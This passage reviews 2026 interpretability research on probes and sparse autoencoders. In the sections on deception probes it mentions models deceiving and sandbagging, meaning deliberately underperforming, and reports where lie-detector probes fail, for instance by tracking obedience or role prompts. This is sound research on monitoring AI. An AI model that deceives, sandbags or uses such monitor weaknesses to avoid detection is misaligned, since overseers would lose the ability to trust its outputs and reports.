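Selectivity depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize. The same linear probe's accuracy on random tags ranged from 65% to 76% depending on which activations it was given. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the language model's weights were random. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorization is the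 best strategy.

A control task also can't detect a systematic correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property in question. But if every true sentence in the data were also polite, a probe that detected politeness would be just as selective as one that detected truth.

Researchers can design a control to test for a shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) separate successful from failed internal states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Some positions succeed more often than others, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, much like conditional permutation. The real probes beat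 the control probes by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

### Deception probes outside their training data

Developers would like to use probes to monitor models for deception, but the probes would have to work in situations their training data didn't cover. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's responses in role-playing scenarios, which GPT-4o had labelled as honest or deceptive. When they tested it on three other datasets, the AUC was 0.87 on one insider-trading task, 0.71 on another, and 0.61 on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms.

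Probes trained directly on the new datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the necessary information. The role-playing probe had relied on directions that didn't transfer.

Yoo and Skapars looked for directions that did by searching for a small subset of the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. They trained the probe only on role-playing data but used labels from the new dataset to choose the subset. With 8 to 15 directions, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading task and from 0.61 to 0.83 on sandbagging. A developer worried about an unforeseen kind of deception wouldn't have those labels, so these figures show what is possible in principle.

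A second method needed no labels from the new data. A language model read the examples at both ends of each direction, described the contrast, and rated how well the contrast was likely to generalize. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions reached 0.88 on insider trading but only 0.66 on sandbagging. Choosing the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily gave no improvement. The study covers one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the model uses the directions they found.

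In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested several things that such probes might detect instead of deception. They had three language models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther, and collected 8,916 responses. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

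In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt predicted the label perfectly and a probe could succeed by recognizing the role. In the second test, the true and false answers both followed the role-playing prompt, so the prompt no longer predicted the label. A third test separated truth from following instructions. For example, when the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, above "[11]", which is formatted as requested but wrong.

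The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer with its own prompt | Same prompt for both | Obedience reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
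| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe, with obedience and truth opposed | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All five earlier probes did well in the first test but worse than guessing in the third. A probe with an AUC of 0.03 has still found something, because it ranks the answers almost perfectly in the wrong order, as a probe for obedience would.

The new probe's training data included questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, so its perfect score in the third test is unsurprising. Its 0.98 in the second test is better evidence, because its training data didn't include those roles. But the probe may still rely on correlations that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role-playing prompt.

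Whether a probe passes these tests also depends on how a lie is defined. A probe that tracked the flat-earther's beliefs would fail, but it might accurately detect whether an answer fits the role, in which case "lie detector" would simply be the wrong name for it.

### Information that is readable but not used

Suppose two activations are both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers use only the first. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will rely on both equally. Setting the second activation to zero then halves the probe's score but leaves the model's answer unchanged.

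Researchers can test whether a model uses a property that a probe detects by removing that property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find a property's direction, deleted that direction from the activations, and measured the change in the model's performance. They found that how well a probe can detect a property need not match how important the property is to the task.

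Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the idea to single latents. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give factual statements the wrong label, "True" or "False". An existing truth probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers then ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how strongly a small change in the latent affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

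They then removed 16 latents at a time and reran the model. The table shows how often the model's answer changed and how far the probe's score shifted relative to its original size.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
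| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the latents most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score three times as much as removing those high on both rankings, but changed half as many of the model's answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers changed, because removing the aligned latents reduced the activations' overall size more than twice as much. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits hadn't simply broken it.

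The study's title suggests a sharper split between what a probe reads and what the model uses than these results support. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model uses what the probe reads, at least partly. The latents in the first row were selected using the probe and how active each latent was, without any information about the model's answers, and they changed nearly as many answers. Activity matters because a latent can be closely aligned with a probe but rarely be active. The safer conclusion is that a probe's weights alone are not enough to identify which latents the model uses.

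A latent can change a model's answer without representing truth. In one test on 800 statements, removing the 16 latents high on both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%. Removing latents that merely favoured the word "True" would have had the same effect. The advantage of latents high on both rankings over other probe-aligned latents was also smaller when the researchers ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the rest (12.2% against 8.5%).

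### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

These experiments use latents as units of analysis, so it matters whether the latents are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to form each case. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as concepts do in text. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 latents, and counted a true direction as recovered if some latent pointed nearly the same way.

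All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each case, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance.

An autoencoder can approximate its input well without finding the true directions, because in 100 dimensions many combinations of latents give nearly the same sum. Common directions also contribute more to the variance. By a rough calculation from the frequencies in the simulation, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all appearances. An autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance while missing most of the rare directions, which may include the specialized concepts researchers are looking for.

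Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones, much as Venet and colleagues compared gene signatures with random gene sets. One version had fixed random decoder directions, and another had a random encoder. In a third, each decoder direction could move during training but had to stay close to its random starting point. The table shows results for BatchTopK, a common design, on Gemma-2-2B.

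| Version | Variance explained | Concept read from one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third column gives the accuracy of classifying texts, for example by topic, using only the most useful latent. The last column gives scores for edits meant to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

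The researchers also measured interpretability by having a language model describe each of 200 latents from texts that activated it. A second model then used each description to guess which of 100 new texts would activate that latent. The fully trained version scored 0.90 and the version whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.87, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

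So an autoencoder that scores 0.87 on this test may have learned much less than its developers think. Likewise, a single latent that matches a concept may not show that the autoencoder learned that concept, because some of 73,728 random directions will line up with almost any topic. The latent would still match the topic in new text, so this isn't a chance correlation in the sense used here. It picks up a real signal that is spread widely through the data, as a random gene set does when it predicts survival.

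However, the claim that random versions "match" trained ones is too strong. It relies on choosing the best random version separately for each measure, and no single random version did as well as the trained one on all of them. Trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across models and layers, and did significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons for each of the other two measures in the table.

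The near-random version could also learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). This still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Its encoder, which determines when each latent is active, was trained as usual. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

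Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than of sparse autoencoders, but they also draw a conclusion about TopK itself. Partly random TopK versions also did nearly as well as trained ones on real activations, and the researchers conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. But if these measures can't confirm that an autoencoder has found the right directions, they can't rule it out either. TopK also did best on a second synthetic benchmark, in which features were correlated.

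Another weakness of TopK is that allowing more latents to be active at once can make rare ones less likely to stay active when a sentence is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. When they raised the limit from 32 active latents to 128, the probability that a rare latent active for one sentence stayed active for a paraphrase fell from 0.65 to 0.50, even though the autoencoder reproduced the activations more accurately. Many rare latents ranked only just high enough to be active, so a small change in wording could deactivate them. Some latents may be meant to respond to wording, but one that is supposed to represent a meaning should stay active for a paraphrase.

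### Knockoffs on latents

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used knockoffs, the synthetic copies made without looking at the labels, to find latents associated with sentiment. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation from the 32,768 in an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The procedure selected 129 of those 512 at a target false discovery rate of 0.1.

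Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious. The second figure doesn't follow, because a latent that carries information can still go unselected if the test lacked power or another latent carries the same information.

Based on the reported numbers, the procedure appears to have missed some relevant latents. A latent's W is its importance minus its knockoff's, and null latents should have positive and negative values equally often. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive W, so at most 180 had a negative one. The surplus of at least 152 is a rough estimate of the number of relevant latents. If about 13 of the 129 selected latents are false discoveries, the procedure found about 116 relevant latents and missed about 36, though chance could easily shift this estimate by 20.

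Null latents produce even the most negative values by chance, but Enkhbayar also interprets these values as a sign of actively misleading latents. The procedure selected latents for having a large W, which helps explain why their average W was 5.4 times the average size of the others'.

The percentages describe only the 512 most active latents, which are 1.6% of the total. Choosing latents by activity, without using the labels, doesn't bias the test, but it probably excludes many rare ones. A selected latent may also be only a stand-in for one that the test left out, just as scanner type could stand in for an unrecorded inability to walk.

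A more serious problem is that Enkhbayar made the knockoffs as if the latents were normally distributed. Latents in such autoencoders are never negative and are zero most of the time. One of the selected latents was active in only 5% of the sentences, but a normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero. The guarantee requires the latent and its copy to be exchangeable, and they aren't, because counting zeros would tell them apart. The limit that Barber and colleagues derived for imperfect knockoffs doesn't help, because swapping the two would produce data that are impossible under the true distribution, which makes the discrepancy infinite.

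The actual false discovery rate may still be close to 10%. Researchers could check this by generating artificial labels from a known set of latents and counting how many latents outside that set the procedure selects. Even a rate of 10% would be an average over repeated studies, so Enkhbayar's statement that at most 10% of these 129 discoveries are false would still be wrong.

The test also concerns labels that people gave to film reviews. Enkhbayar didn't change any latents, so the results don't show whether Pythia uses the selected ones for anything. To find out, a researcher could remove them and check whether the model's continuations of a review become less positive or negative. As a control, the researcher could remove equally active latents that weren't selected.

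### Very large activations

Removing latents one at a time can give a misleading ranking. In many language models, a few activations become extremely large at certain positions, often the start of the text. A single direction can then account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this distorts two standard measures.

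The first is variance explained. If the dominant direction has a share s of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − s).

An autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The second is importance, which they measured by how much the language model's prediction error rose when they removed a latent. They trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and checked whether each important latent had a close match in another run. For GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 expected among 50 latents chosen at random.

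Many combinations of latents can produce the same dominant signal. Suppose the signal's value is 160, and two latents have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), where the first number is the component along the dominant direction. Activating each at 100 gives exactly (160, 0) because the perpendicular components cancel, but another run may use a different pair. Removing the first latent leaves (80, −60), and the perpendicular error of 60 can swamp the much smaller activations that carry the rest of the information. The latent then looks important even if it represents nothing in particular.

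To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

Their main correction is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing autoencoder, researchers can instead leave latents partly aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking. This excludes at most 4% of the latents in use and raised the share to 77.5–96%. Two Gemma models, in which the dominant direction was weaker, barely needed either correction.

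A latent that recurs in every run can still be a poor description of what the model does, just as scanner type would pass stability selection. Delisle and Tan therefore tested whether changing five of the top 50 latents could switch a model between "is" and "are". The change had to switch the verb when the subject of the sentence changed, without affecting the model's choice when only another noun changed. With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the aligned latents, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively.
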